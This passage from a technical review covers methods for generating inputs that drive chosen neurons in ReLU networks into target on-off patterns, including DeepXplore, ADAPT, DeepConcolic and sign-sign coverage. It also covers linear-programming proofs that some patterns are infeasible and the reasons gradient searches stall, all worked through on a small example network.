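The experiments used three MNIST networks, each with five to eight hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons, and three CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST, an average of 97 to 99 per cent of the chosen neurons rose in value when one, two, three or five were chosen, and 91 per cent rose when ten were chosen. On CIFAR-10, with ten to fifty chosen neurons, the average was 88 to 92 per cent. On CIFAR-10, 91 to 97 per cent of the neurons chosen by the Tarantula or Ochiai score rose, but only 65 to 81 per cent of those chosen by D\*.

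A neuron counts as a success here if its value increased at all. One that goes from 3 to 3.1 counts, although it was already on, and so does one whose pre-activation goes from −2 to −1.9, although it stays off. The figures are also averages over neurons, which can be much higher than the share of images that moved every chosen neuron in the right direction. If 91 per cent of ten neurons rise on average, then 0.9 neurons per image fail to rise. The share of images in which all ten rise could be anything from 10 per cent, if no image has more than one failure, to 91 per cent, if all ten neurons fail together in the remaining images. If each neuron rose independently with probability 0.91, the share would be 39 per cent.

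The misclassification rate doesn't closely follow the share of chosen neurons that rose. When the generator raised a single neuron chosen by Ochiai, the first MNIST network misclassified 84 per cent of the new images, compared with 41 per cent for a randomly chosen neuron. The choice of neuron therefore mattered, but many errors came from the change to the image alone. On CIFAR-10, 81 per cent of the neurons rose when D\* chose ten of them, yet the first network misclassified only 10 per cent of these images, compared with 21 per cent for ten random neurons.

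### Switching on one inactive neuron

DeepXplore counts a neuron as active only when its output passes a threshold, so a rise in output alone is not enough. Its objective, given in the previous section, adds the output of an inactive neuron to a term for disagreement between networks. For each seed, Pei and colleagues randomly pick one network to deviate from the others. At every step, they also randomly pick a neuron that no earlier test has activated.

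DeepXplore's search loop stops as soon as the networks disagree, whether or not the chosen neuron is on. It also picks a neuron again at every step, so it rarely pushes the same one for long. The search therefore has no fixed target pattern, and the results don't include how often it reached one. Pei and colleagues note that the method could maximise several neurons together, but they chose one at a time for clarity.

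Most of their image experiments restricted the search further, to making the whole image brighter or darker. The program averages the gradient over all pixels and changes every pixel by the same amount. This keeps the content of the picture intact but confines the search to a single line. In the small network, such a change adds the same amount to x1 and x2. Starting from the seed (0, 1), the pre-activation of neuron 3, −x1 + x2, therefore stays at 1, and no change in brightness can turn neuron 3 off.

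The tests covered fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets. The MNIST networks were versions of LeNet, an early design for reading digits, with 52, 148 and 268 neurons. The ImageNet networks had between 14,888 and 94,059 neurons. Of the other nine networks, three steered cars, three detected malicious PDF files and three detected malicious Android apps. From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements on MNIST, between 1,969 and 1,996 on ImageNet, and 2,000 for each Android network. The lowest count, 789, came from one of the PDF networks. These counts measure disagreements between networks, not how often the chosen neurons activated.

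In one experiment, Pei and colleagues isolated the effect of aiming at neurons. They ran the search on MNIST three times without the neuron term (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it (λ₂ = 1), and counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded 0.25.

| Run | Coverage without the term | Coverage with the term | Disagreements without | Disagreements with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 |
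| 2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 |

The term increased coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10 to 14 per cent. Pei and colleagues consider the gain worthwhile because it made the images more diverse. But they measure diversity as the average pixel difference between the new images and their seed, which shows that the search moved further from the seed but not whether the new images differ more from one another.

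DeepXplore's images covered on average 34.4 per cent more neurons than the same number of images chosen at random from the test set. The small effect of λ₂ suggests that, at least on MNIST, most of such an advantage comes from altering the images at all rather than from aiming at particular neurons.

Neuron coverage is easy to raise without targeting particular neurons, because one image switches on many at once. Sun and colleagues found that the MNIST images of the digit zero alone switched on more than 90 per cent of the neurons in each of ten networks.

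Pei and colleagues also report reaching 100 per cent coverage quickly, for example in about seven seconds from nine MNIST seeds and about 44 seconds from 35 ImageNet seeds. For their image networks, however, these figures exclude the fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They say they excluded these layers because some neurons there are very hard to activate. Including those neurons would have shown how well a search can reach a chosen target.

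### Learning which neurons to choose

DeepXplore chooses its inactive neurons at random, and later tools replaced this with more deliberate rules. According to Lee and colleagues, DLFuzz (2018) offers four: neurons that past tests covered often, neurons that they covered rarely, neurons with large weights, and neurons close to their threshold. No fixed rule worked everywhere. DLFuzz performed well on LeNet-5, but on ResNet-50, a much larger network for photographs, it did worse than a simple random approach. (Both comparisons used a variant of neuron coverage that counts the neurons with the highest outputs in each layer.)

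ADAPT, from 2020, therefore adjusts its rule for choosing neurons while the test is running. It describes every neuron by 29 yes-or-no features. Seventeen never change, such as the type of layer, its depth in the network and the size of the neuron's weights. The other twelve depend on the tests so far, such as whether the neuron has ever been on and how often. A rule consists of 29 numbers, one per feature, and a neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has. If a rule gives 0.9 to neurons that have never been on, 0.4 to neurons in the first quarter of the layers and −0.2 to fully connected layers, a neuron with all three features and no others scores 1.1. ADAPT chooses the ten neurons with the highest scores.

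The search then adds the gradient of the sum of these ten neurons' values to the image. Lee and colleagues' printed formula omits each neuron's activation function, so the values are pre-activations. An inactive ReLU neuron can therefore still contribute to the gradient, unlike in DeepXplore. After three steps along the same gradient, the program chooses neurons again. It keeps each image that increases coverage and stays close enough to the seed, and later searches continue from these images.

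ADAPT starts with random rules and records what each one covers. It then selects a small set of recent rules that together covered the most, combines them into new rules and repeats the process. ADAPT credits a rule for everything its images newly cover, including neurons the rule didn't choose. So it learns which neurons give a useful direction for changing an image, not which ones it can reliably switch on. The ten chosen neurons may stay off while others turn on.

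Lee and colleagues compared ADAPT with five existing techniques on four networks and two datasets, using two coverage criteria. ADAPT achieved higher coverage and found more adversarial inputs in every setting. On average, it was three times as effective at increasing coverage and six times as effective at finding adversarial inputs. These ratios support the claim that the choice of neurons matters, and the comparison is fair if every tool had the same amount of time. The ratios don't measure the share of searches that activated their target neurons.

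### Aiming at three signs

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* targets joint patterns in triplets of neurons rather than single neurons. Each triplet has two neurons in one layer and one in the next. To cover a triplet, the test set must produce all four on-off combinations for each pair of neurons in it. Four images can be enough, for example if they give the three neurons the signs − − −, − + +, + − + and + + −.

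The generator picks a triplet at random from those not yet fully covered and looks for a missing setting. If the missing setting has neuron i on, neuron j off and neuron q on, the search maximises

(output of i) − (output of j) + (output of q).

It combines this with DeepXplore's term for disagreement between networks. Unlike DeepXplore's neuron term, the expression includes a neuron that should turn off, so it aims at a three-sign target pattern.

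Because the expression uses neuron outputs, however, the search can stall before it reaches the target. Suppose the target in the small network is neuron 1 off and neurons 2 and 5 on, and the search uses only the three-neuron expression. At the seed (0, 1), neurons 2 and 5 are off, so their outputs have zero gradient and only neuron 1 affects the first step. With a step size of 0.1, the search moves to (−0.4, 0.9), where neuron 1 is off as required but neurons 2 and 5 are still off. All three outputs now have zero gradient, so the search can't move again. A margin loss that divides each term by the length of the neuron's gradient, as described in the previous section, reaches the target from the same seed in eight steps, with the same step size and a margin of 0.1.

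The study tested its criterion on three LeNet networks for MNIST and allowed only brightness changes. Ten random images covered 8.9 per cent of the triplets, and 550 guided images covered 31 per cent. Neuron coverage with the same number of guided images was 98.5 per cent, so joint settings were much harder to produce than single active neurons, even when the generator aimed at them. The smallest network, LeNet-1, reached only about 11.6 per cent. Its most common pattern had every neuron on, so the missing settings were those with inactive neurons.

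The 31 per cent measures coverage of the whole criterion, not how often an image covered its target triplet. LeNet-5 alone has 651,720 triplets, so even if each of the 550 images had fully covered its target, those targets would make up less than one in a thousand of the total. Nearly all the coverage must therefore have come from triplets that the images happened to cover. The success rate for the target triplets could have been anywhere from near zero to near 100 per cent with almost no effect on the total.

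The networks disagreed on 483 of the 550 images, or 87.8 per cent. The study treats this as a high rate of error detection. But its program also started from images on which the networks already disagreed, so the search may not have caused some of the disagreements.

### Changing one neuron and holding its layer still

Sun and colleagues' sign-sign coverage criterion constrains the signs of far more neurons. It requires a pair of inputs between which one neuron in a layer and one in the next layer change sign, while all the other neurons in the first layer keep theirs. For small MNIST networks, they found such pairs by linear programming, an exact method that works within one activation region. For larger networks, they used a gradient search.

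A is the first input, B is the second, and ε is the step size. The program receives the two neurons that should flip and proceeds as follows.

1. Take the next image A from the dataset.
2. Choose a starting point B and a step size ε.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 7 up to a fixed number of times.
4. If A and B meet the full condition, return them as the result.
5. Update ε.
6. If A and B violate a widened form of the condition, subtract ε times the gradient from B.
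7. Otherwise, add ε times the gradient to B.
8. If no image A has led to a result, return nothing.

For line 2, Sun and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method, an adversarial attack whose steps use only the sign of the gradient. B therefore starts as a slightly adversarially perturbed copy of A.

In the small network, the full condition on line 4 requires neurons 1 and 4 to change sign between A and B while neurons 2 and 3 keep theirs. The widened condition on line 6 only requires neurons 2 and 3 to keep their signs. If either has flipped, B has gone too far, and line 6 moves it back towards A. If neither has flipped but the full condition still fails, neuron 1 or 4 has yet to flip, and line 7 moves B further away. The binary search on line 5 adapts ε at each step so that B can settle between too near and too far.

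This scheme makes sense if B moves away from A along a fairly straight path, on which the neurons of a layer flip one after another. Unless some of them flip back, the full condition can hold only after the chosen neuron has flipped and before any other neuron in its layer does, so the chosen neuron must flip first. Each image A usually gives only one such neuron per layer, which is why the program needs line 1. To cover a layer of 64 neurons, the dataset must contain, for each neuron, an image for which it flips first.

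Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that the algorithm uses the test condition as its optimisation objective, but the gradient on lines 6 and 7 is that of the network's own function, as mentioned in the previous section. (They define this function as returning a label, which has no useful gradient, so a working program must use a score or a loss instead.)

The small network shows how this can go wrong. Let A be (3, −1), where neurons 1, 2 and 4 are on and neuron 3 is off, and suppose the network's score is the output of neuron 4. The gradient of the score at A is (8, 16). The pair for neurons 1 and 4 needs an input where both are off. Moving down the gradient works, since it leads to (1, −5), which meets the full condition. But line 7 moves B up the gradient as long as neurons 2 and 3 keep their signs, and this raises z1 when it should fall. Line 6 reverses the direction only when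 neuron 2 turns off. The program may still find a suitable input after reversing, but its gradient doesn't guide it to one. A search that instead uses the margin loss for the target (−, +, −, −), with a margin of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, gets from A to a suitable input, (0.6, −3), in four steps.

On CIFAR-10 the program nevertheless achieved sign-sign coverage of more than 90 per cent. This is the closest figure here to a success rate for joint patterns, because it is the share of prescribed sign changes for which the test set contains a suitable pair of inputs. It is still a poor guide to how often a single search succeeds, since the program can go through the whole dataset for each target. If a search from one image had only a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, 230 images would be enough to reach 90 per cent of the targets. Sun and colleagues don't report how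 many images or steps the program needed.

On average, 84.36 per cent of the CIFAR-10 tests were adversarial examples. The sign changes may not be the cause, because B starts from an adversarial attack and then follows the gradient of the network's own function, which would probably change many labels whichever neurons the tester had chosen. In another experiment by Sun and colleagues, two convolutional networks trained on MNIST reached 99.7 and 100 per cent coverage for one set of neuron pairs, but only 1.6 and 7.6 per cent of the tests were adversarial examples. High coverage can therefore occur with very different rates of misclassification.

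For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used VGG16, a network with millions of neurons, and sampled 2,000 targets at random. The first part of each target was a group of neurons instead of a single one, and the whole group has to flip while the rest of the layer keeps its signs. The groups contained at most 0.1, 0.5 or 1 per cent of the layer, so the smallest setting allows up to four neurons to flip in a layer of 4,096. The shares of adversarial examples were 10.5, 13.6 and 14.6 per cent for the three sizes, and the smaller groups led to adversarial examples with smaller changes to the image. Sun and colleagues give no coverage for this experiment, so we can't tell from it how many of the 2,000 targets the search reached.

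## Which patterns can no input produce, and how can that be shown?

When a search fails to produce the target pattern, the tester needs to know whether to try again or give up. If the target fixes the sign of every hidden neuron, solving a linear program (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) either finds an input or proves that none exists. If the target leaves some signs open, an exact solver may have to check exponentially many cases. Some tools avoid this by fixing the open signs themselves, but a proof that no input exists then applies only to the signs they chose.

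### Two impossible patterns in the small network

The three first-layer neurons of the small network receive only two inputs, so their pre-activations can't vary independently. For every input,

z1 + 2.5·z2 + 4·z3 = (4x1 + x2) − 5x2 + (−4x1 + 4x2) = 0.

If all three neurons were off, all three terms would be negative and couldn't add up to zero, so no input produces the pattern minus, minus, minus. If all three were on, no term would be negative, so the sum could be zero only if every term were zero, which happens only at the origin (0, 0). Sun and colleagues count zero as on, so the all-on pattern occurs only there. (If zero counted as off, the origin would instead be the only input with all three neurons off.) The other six patterns each fill a wedge of the plane.

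With biases, the weighted sum would equal b1 + 2.5·b2 + 4·b3 for every input, where b1, b2 and b3 are the three biases. If that number is positive or negative, one of the eight patterns is still impossible. When it is positive, that is the all-off pattern, and the all-on pattern fills a triangle. When it is negative, the two patterns swap.

Suppose a tester doesn't know this and runs the margin-loss search for all three neurons off, with a margin of 0.1. The shortfall of neuron i is 0.1 + zi, or zero if that is negative. Because the weighted sum of the pre-activations is zero, the shortfalls t1, t2 and t3 must satisfy

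t1 + 2.5·t2 + 4·t3 ≥ 0.1·(1 + 2.5 + 4) = 0.75.

The loss is the unweighted sum of the shortfalls. It is smallest when only neuron 3 has a shortfall, because t3 has a coefficient of 4 in the inequality. The loss therefore can't fall below 0.75/4 = 0.1875. It reaches this value only at (−0.0375, 0.05), where the pre-activations are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.0875, so neuron 3 still has the wrong sign.

With a fixed step of 0.1, the search doesn't get that far. Starting from (0, 1), it lowers the loss from 2.2 to 0.3 in seven steps and then cycles forever through the same eight points, one of which is the origin. A tester who counts zero as off would stop there, apparently successful, but the slightest change to the input would undo the result.

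The identity proves that the all-off pattern is infeasible. The failed search alone does not, because the previous section's search for neuron 1 off and neurons 2 and 5 on also stalled with wrong signs, although suitable inputs exist. For a first-layer target the loss is convex, so a true minimum above zero proves that no permitted input meets the margins, but some input may still produce the right signs. For example, if both inputs must stay between −0.02 and 0.02, no input meets a margin of 0.1 for plus, minus, plus, but (0, 0.02) produces those signs.

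### From a full pattern to a linear program

The same reasoning works for a whole network, because every pre-activation is an affine function of the input once a target fixes every sign. Sun and colleagues write this with two variables per neuron, u before the ReLU and v after it:

- if the neuron must be on, u ≥ 0 and v = u,
- if the neuron must be off, u < 0 and v = 0,
- in both cases, u is the weighted sum of the v values from the previous layer plus the bias.

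Limits on the pixels add further linear constraints. Linear-program solvers can't handle a strict inequality such as u < 0, so a tester needs a margin here too. Instead of choosing the margin, the tester can have the solver maximise it. If the largest possible margin is positive, the solver also returns an input with the required signs. For the all-off pattern, the identity gives 0 ≤ −7.5 times the margin, so the largest margin is zero.

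An infeasible linear program has a certificate, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. In the example, the multipliers are 1, 2.5 and 4. Finding them may require a solver, but anyone can check them by multiplying the constraints by them and adding the results, without trusting the solver or its rounding.

Patterns can also be infeasible because of how two layers fit together. Where the first layer has the signs plus, minus, plus, neuron 4 computes 2a1 + a3. Neither term can be negative, so neuron 4 can't be off there, although it is off at (0, −1). Applying this kind of argument to every wedge gives the full list for the small network:

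| First-layer signs | Second-layer signs that occur |
|---|---|
| + − + | + − + , + + + , + + − |
| + − − | + + − |
| + + − | − + + , + + + , + + − |
| − + − | − + + |
| − + + | − + + , − − + , + − + |
| − − + | + − + |

Only 12 of the 64 conceivable patterns fill a region, so a full pattern chosen at random would usually be impossible.

Not every image classifier has this shortage of inputs relative to neurons. If a first layer has 64 neurons with linearly independent weights and an image has 784 pixels, each of the 2^64 first-layer patterns has a list of 784 numbers that produces it. Only the pixel range, or a limit on the distance from the seed, can then make a first-layer pattern infeasible. But convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, often have far more neurons than the image has pixels. One network discussed below has 21,632 first-layer neurons for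 784 pixels, so that layer's pre-activations satisfy at least 20,848 independent relations like the one in the example.

### Partial patterns need a search through cases

A star in the target makes gradient search easier, because the search ignores that neuron. It can make an exact method harder, because the neuron's sign may affect later neurons and the solver then has to check both signs. With k such neurons, the solver may need to solve up to 2^k linear programs.

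Sometimes one argument rules out a target pattern regardless of which first-layer neurons are on. One target requires neurons 5 and 6 to be off and leaves the others unspecified. But z5 + 3·z6 = 18·a2 + 22·a3, and the ReLU outputs a2 and a3 are never negative. The sum therefore can't be negative, so neurons 5 and 6 can't both be off.

The target (+, \*, \*, −, −, \*) takes more work. It requires neuron 1 on and neurons 4 and 5 off. The fact that ReLU outputs are never negative isn't enough to rule it out, because outputs of 0.1, 1 and 2 from the first layer would turn both neurons off. The solver has to check whether the first layer can produce such outputs, so it splits on neuron 2:

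- If neuron 2 is off, z4 is 2a1 + a3, which can't be negative whatever neuron 3 does.
- If neuron 2 is on, the identity forces z3 to zero or below, so a3 is zero. Then z5 is 3a1 + 6a2, which can't be negative.

Neither branch contains a suitable input, so no input can produce the target. Two checks covered all four sign combinations because splitting on neuron 3 was unnecessary.

A mixed-integer program leaves this splitting to a general-purpose solver. It adds a variable d for each open neuron, which must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's pre-activation z lies between known bounds l (negative) and h (positive), its output a must satisfy

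a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ h·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

With d = 1 these inequalities force a = z, and with d = 0 they force a = 0. Tight bounds help the solver discard combinations early.

Satisfiability solvers treat each neuron's sign as a true-or-false variable and extend a partial pattern one neuron at a time. NeuralSAT combines this search with linear programs and faster estimates of each neuron's range. When a partial pattern leads to a contradiction, the solver records a rule that excludes the conflicting combination of signs from the rest of the search. In the example, one such rule would be that neurons 1 and 2 can't both have their present signs if neuron 4 is off.

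*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* describes VeriStable, a successor to NeuralSAT that looks for stable neurons, meaning neurons whose sign is already fixed by the decisions so far. Neuron 3 in the second branch above is stable. VeriStable also explores branches in parallel and restarts searches that go badly. With these changes, it solved 12 times as many verification problems as NeuralSAT. Those problems were about whether a network has a given property, not whether a chosen pattern is feasible, but the search over partial patterns is the same.

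No such improvement makes the problem easy in the worst case. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues state that deciding whether any tests meet a given requirement of this kind is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is quick, but no known method can, for every network, quickly find a suitable input or prove that none exists.

Fixing more signs makes the exact problem easier. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) translates a classifier into logical formulas to prove which inputs receive a given class. The user can fix some neurons on or off and steer the solver's first guess for others. In a proof-of-concept experiment with a layer-by-layer version of the encoding, fixing neurons let the program finish problems that had previously timed out. But if the tester wanted those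 signs left open, proving a pattern infeasible with them fixed does not prove it infeasible with them open.

### Concolic testing

Concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") testing, a method from ordinary software testing, is designed to make this trade. The tester runs a program on a real input, records its path, and asks a solver for an input that takes a slightly different path. Sun and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks in 2018 in a tool called DeepConcolic. To switch on a chosen neuron, the tool proceeds as follows.

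1. Run the stored inputs and pick the one that comes closest to switching the neuron on.
2. Record the signs of all neurons in the layers before the chosen one.
3. Write a linear program that keeps those signs and reverses the sign of the chosen neuron. Leave the other neurons in its layer and all later neurons free.
4. Solve for the input nearest to the stored one.
5. Keep the result if it is close enough to a correctly labelled image. Otherwise try again until the time allowed runs out.

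The distance in step 4 has to be linear, so the tool measures it as the largest change to any single pixel. For sign-sign coverage, the program also fixes the signs this criterion prescribes for the two layers.

In the small network, the goal is to switch on neuron 5 starting from the seed (0, 1). The program keeps the first-layer signs at plus, minus, plus, which makes z5 = 17x1 − 2x2. The nearest solution raises x1 and lowers x2 by 2/19 each, giving about (0.105, 0.895). No input with these first-layer signs can switch on neuron 5 with a smaller maximum change. A gradient search doesn't guarantee that its solution is the nearest.

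The linear program for switching off neuron 4 from the same seed is infeasible, because neuron 4 can't be off while the first layer has the signs that the program fixes. Neuron 4 is off at (0, −1), so this infeasibility doesn't prove that no input can switch it off. Sun and colleagues say that linear programming will return a pair of inputs if one exists, but this guarantee holds only for the fixed signs.

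The method was tested on ten fully connected MNIST networks with three to five hidden layers and 152 to 378 hidden neurons. Each network classified at least 97 per cent of the validation images correctly. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7 to 100 per cent. It was at least 98.5 per cent for every network with three or four hidden layers. The three lowest results, from 86.7 to 89.1 per cent, all came from networks with five hidden layers.

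Some of the uncovered pairs may still be feasible. The network with the lowest coverage has about 23,000 pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, so the method left roughly 3,000 uncovered. Each failure shows only that the program found no suitable input from the seeds it tried. Sun and colleagues suggest using more seed images for the deeper layers, which would help only if some of the uncovered pairs are feasible.

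### A proof about one seed

A DeepConcolic tutorial shows how little an infeasible result can mean. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a network that recognises six activities, such as walking and lying down, from 561 measurements taken by a smartphone's motion sensors. The network's last layer has one neuron per activity. With a single recording as the seed, the tool searched for an input that would activate neuron 0 of that layer, but the linear program was infeasible. All 100 attempts in the run failed.

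Berthier and colleagues conclude that no input within the permitted distance of the seed activates the neuron. That conclusion is probably too broad, because the program considered only inputs that produce the signs it had recorded for the earlier layers. It also required a minimum distance from the seed, which excluded the closest inputs.

The recorded signs are also doubtful, because the tool read the earlier layers' values after their ReLUs, where no value is negative, and so counted every neuron in those layers as on. This explains why one recording seemed to give 99.4 per cent neuron coverage. If the linear program required all those neurons to be on, it may have excluded the region that contains the seed.

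The previous run, which used a different randomly chosen recording and another search method, reached 100 per cent neuron coverage. It only had to search for inputs that activate neurons 2, 3 and 5 of the last layer. Neuron 0 must therefore have been active already for that run's seed, an ordinary recording from the test data. This means a neuron can be easy to activate despite an infeasible result.

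A report of infeasibility should therefore state the permitted pixel range, the distance limit, the seed and every sign that the program fixed. If the program fixed signs that the target leaves open, the tester has to check the other combinations before calling the target infeasible.

### Which patterns occur at all

Two recent studies look at the whole set of patterns instead of one target at a time. In *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, Chaudhari and Moura (2025) calculate each pattern's probability, which is the chance that an input drawn from a known distribution falls into that pattern's region. An infeasible pattern has probability zero, but a feasible one can be so rare that no realistic sample contains it.

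A network with 48 hidden neurons has about 280 trillion conceivable patterns, too many to calculate one by one. Chaudhari and Moura therefore go through the layers in order, fixing each neuron that is almost certainly on or off and branching on the uncertain ones, up to a limit. They tried this on an MNIST network with three layers of 16 neurons, using a separate normal distribution for each digit.

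When the search branched only on neurons with a 40–60 per cent chance of being on, its list contained the patterns of 1–16 per cent of the test images, depending on the digit. Widening the range to 10–90 per cent raised this to 63–100 per cent, so the method can find most of the patterns that ordinary images produce in a small network.

The search can't certify that a pattern is infeasible. A pattern missing from the list may just be unlikely, and testers often want the unlikely ones. The list can also contain impossible patterns, because the search handles neurons one at a time. If the inputs to the small network are normally distributed around the origin, each first-layer neuron is on half the time, so the search would branch on all three and list all eight patterns, including the two that fill no region.

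Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, ask whether the set of patterns that fill regions stays the same when the weights change slightly. They study networks without biases, like the small one. For a single hidden layer, they show that the set is stable if and only if every group of r neurons has linearly independent weights, where r is the number of inputs or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller. In the small network's first layer, r is 2 and no neuron's weights are a multiple of another's, so a small enough change leaves the same six patterns.

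Stability can fail when there are more inputs. If a third input, x3, is added with zero weight in all three neurons, the identity still holds and the same two patterns are missing, but now r is 3 and the three sets of weights are dependent. Changing neuron 1's weight on x3 to 0.001 makes the weighted sum 0.001·x3, and each of the eight patterns then occurs over a region of inputs. In practice the change may not matter, because turning all three neurons off with a margin of 0.1 would require x3 to be −750 or lower, far outside any pixel range. A tester should therefore include the pixel range in the proof as well as the weights.

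For deeper networks without biases, Finkel and colleagues prove that the set of patterns is stable for almost every choice of weights. They leave networks with biases, which include most image classifiers, to later work.

The linear maps that belong to different patterns satisfy algebraic relations. With one hidden layer, switching a neuron on always adds the same map to the output, whatever the other neurons do. For example, if z5 is the output, switching on neuron 3 always adds −5·z3, or 5x1 − 5x2. These relations can't reveal an infeasible pattern, because they also hold for patterns that no input produces. The all-off pattern, for instance, has a map that sends every input to zero, and only the inequalities on the signs rule the pattern out.

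### What exact methods cost

Linear programs for small networks are quick to solve. Sun and colleagues measured average solving times of 0.49 to 0.94 seconds per program on a laptop for three of their MNIST networks. The programs had between 862 and 1,164 variables and up to 3,894 constraints, and deeper layers generally took longer. At 0.75 seconds per program, trying all 23,000 pairs in their largest network once would take nearly five hours.

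The extra time can increase coverage. Sun and colleagues report that DeepConcolic, starting from one image and using linear programming, reached 97.6 per cent neuron coverage on MNIST, while the gradient-based DeepXplore reached 81 to 83 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller, 85.0 per cent compared with 78 to 83 per cent. DeepXplore finished in seconds, whereas the experiments allowed up to 12 hours, so the figures don't show what coverage a gradient search could reach with equal time.

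Linear programs quickly become slow to solve as networks grow. Berthier and colleagues used a convolutional network with about 27,000 ReLU neurons to classify small grey images of clothing. For sign-sign coverage, a typical linear program had more than 100,000 constraints. Ten attempts with a commercial solver took up to 15 minutes and produced three tests. Ten attempts with a gradient-based version took about 12 minutes and produced seven tests, but its task was easier because it could flip up to a tenth of the earlier layer's neurons instead of exactly one.

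Trying gradient search first therefore makes sense, with exact methods kept for the targets it misses. If the search finds an input, running the network on it once confirms the result. If the search fails, a linear program can determine whether any input produces a full pattern, and a branching solver may do the same for a partial pattern if few signs are undetermined or the permitted distance is small. Sun and colleagues used only gradient search on VGG16, so any targets it missed there remain undecided.

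## Why does the search get stuck when a suitable input exists?

A search for an input that puts a deep neuron in the desired state can get stuck because the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. For example, a network has one input x and a hidden neuron that computes h = ReLU(x − 1), and the search must turn on a neuron in the next layer whose pre-activation is h − 0.5. Any x above 1.5 works. But at x = 0 the hidden neuron is off, and small changes to x leave h at 0 and the next neuron's pre-activation at −0.5. The gradient is therefore zero, so a search that starts at x = 0 stays there.

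With a margin of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, a search from x = 1.25 reaches 1.55 in three steps and succeeds. A search from any seed below 1 doesn't move. Neither does one from exactly 1, because software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero. Yu and Gao expect such cases to be frequent in large networks, where almost any input lies near the boundary of some neuron. Gradient descent on the boundary rarely explores the directions that would switch the neuron on.

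A search can also stall while the gradient is far from zero. Following the gradient may lead to a point where no small change to the input improves the match, the steps may be too long, two neurons may require opposite changes that cancel out, or a limit on the pixels may prevent the change that is needed. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one has occurred.

### Why the trouble starts in the second layer

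A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. In the one-input example, the loss is 0.6 up to x = 1, then falls steadily to 0 at x = 1.6 and is still 0 at x = 2. The line between the points at x = 0 and x = 2 has a height of 0.3 at x = 1, but the loss there is 0.6, so the loss isn't convex.

The loss for a first-layer target is convex because it is a sum of shortfalls, each the larger of zero and an affine function of the input.

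A neuron in the second layer computes a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. These outputs are convex functions of the input, but multiplying one by a negative weight makes it concave. The loss for a neuron that should be on is therefore guaranteed to be convex only if none of its incoming weights is positive, and for a neuron that should be off, only if none is negative. Trained neurons usually have weights of both signs, so neither guarantee applies.

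### Inactive earlier neurons

Linse, Barth and Martinetz study the problem in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024), using functions whose best input they know in advance. Pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and a completely white image gives the highest value. The simplest such function applies ReLU to every pixel and adds up the results. Gradient search raises every pixel that starts above zero to white and never changes the others.

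Leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative values, so every pixel gets a gradient. The dark pixels then change too, but much more slowly than the bright ones. Linse and colleagues call this a race of patterns. In a deep network, the delays can multiply from layer to layer.

To keep the search from getting stuck, ProxyGrad uses the original ReLU to compute the network's output and the leaky slope only to compute the gradient. In the one-input example, a slope of 0.1 changes the loss gradient at x = 0 from 0 to −0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the search takes about 100 steps to reach x = 1 and about six more to switch on the neuron. The network itself stays the same, so the tester can trust the signs at the end.

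Linse and colleagues tested this on ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet. They started from a noisy grey image and changed it to raise the outputs of the network's class neurons. After 10 steps, the average output was about 50 with ProxyGrad and 40 without it. After 500 steps, the averages were about 330 and 300. All steps had the same length, so the gain came from better directions. The gap narrowed from 25 to 10 per cent, which suggests that inactive neurons mostly slowed this search rather than stopping it.

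Using leaky ReLU to compute the output as well as the gradient gave lower values than the unmodified network. A slope of 0.3 in the gradient was too steep, and images meant to show a poncho developed animal faces. These experiments maximised one output, so they don't show how many more target patterns ProxyGrad would reach.

### A gradient that holds only in the current region

Even when every neuron contributes to the gradient, the search can head in the wrong direction. Linse and colleagues give an example with a single pixel x and the function

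LReLU(x) + LReLU(−0.2x),

where LReLU is leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1. The function is 0.98 for a white pixel, 0 for a mid-grey one and 0.1 for a black one. A search that starts from any dark pixel therefore makes it darker and ends at 0.1. If a neuron needed this value to exceed 0.5, the search would fail, although a white pixel satisfies the condition easily.

How often this happens depends on how much the gradient changes from one activation region to the next. Yu and Gao warn that regions in a deep network are small and that a step into another region can have a very different effect than the gradient predicts. But *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many regions have similar affine functions. Crossing a boundary between two such regions would hardly affect the search. The number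 of regions is therefore a poor measure of how hard the search will be.

Dead ends of this kind are hard to recognise from the gradient. On a smooth landscape the gradient shrinks near a minimum, but in a ReLU network it is constant within each region and can be large right next to a dead end. In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore judge a search by its progress and restart it after a set number of very small improvements.

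### Steps that are too long

Suppose two first-layer neurons have the pre-activations x − 1 and 1.05 − x, and both should be on, so x must lie between 1 and 1.05. With a margin of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, a search that starts at 0.97 jumps to 1.07, returns to 0.97 and repeats forever. The loss is convex, so the search fails only because its steps are too large. With a step size of 0.02, it moves to 0.99 and then to 1.01, where both neurons are on.

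Reducing the step size whenever the loss stops falling solves this problem for a first-layer target. For a deeper target, a long step may also land where the earlier neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so smaller steps from there don't help. The search has to return to the input before the long step and take a shorter one, so it should keep a copy of the best input so far.

### Requirements that cancel out

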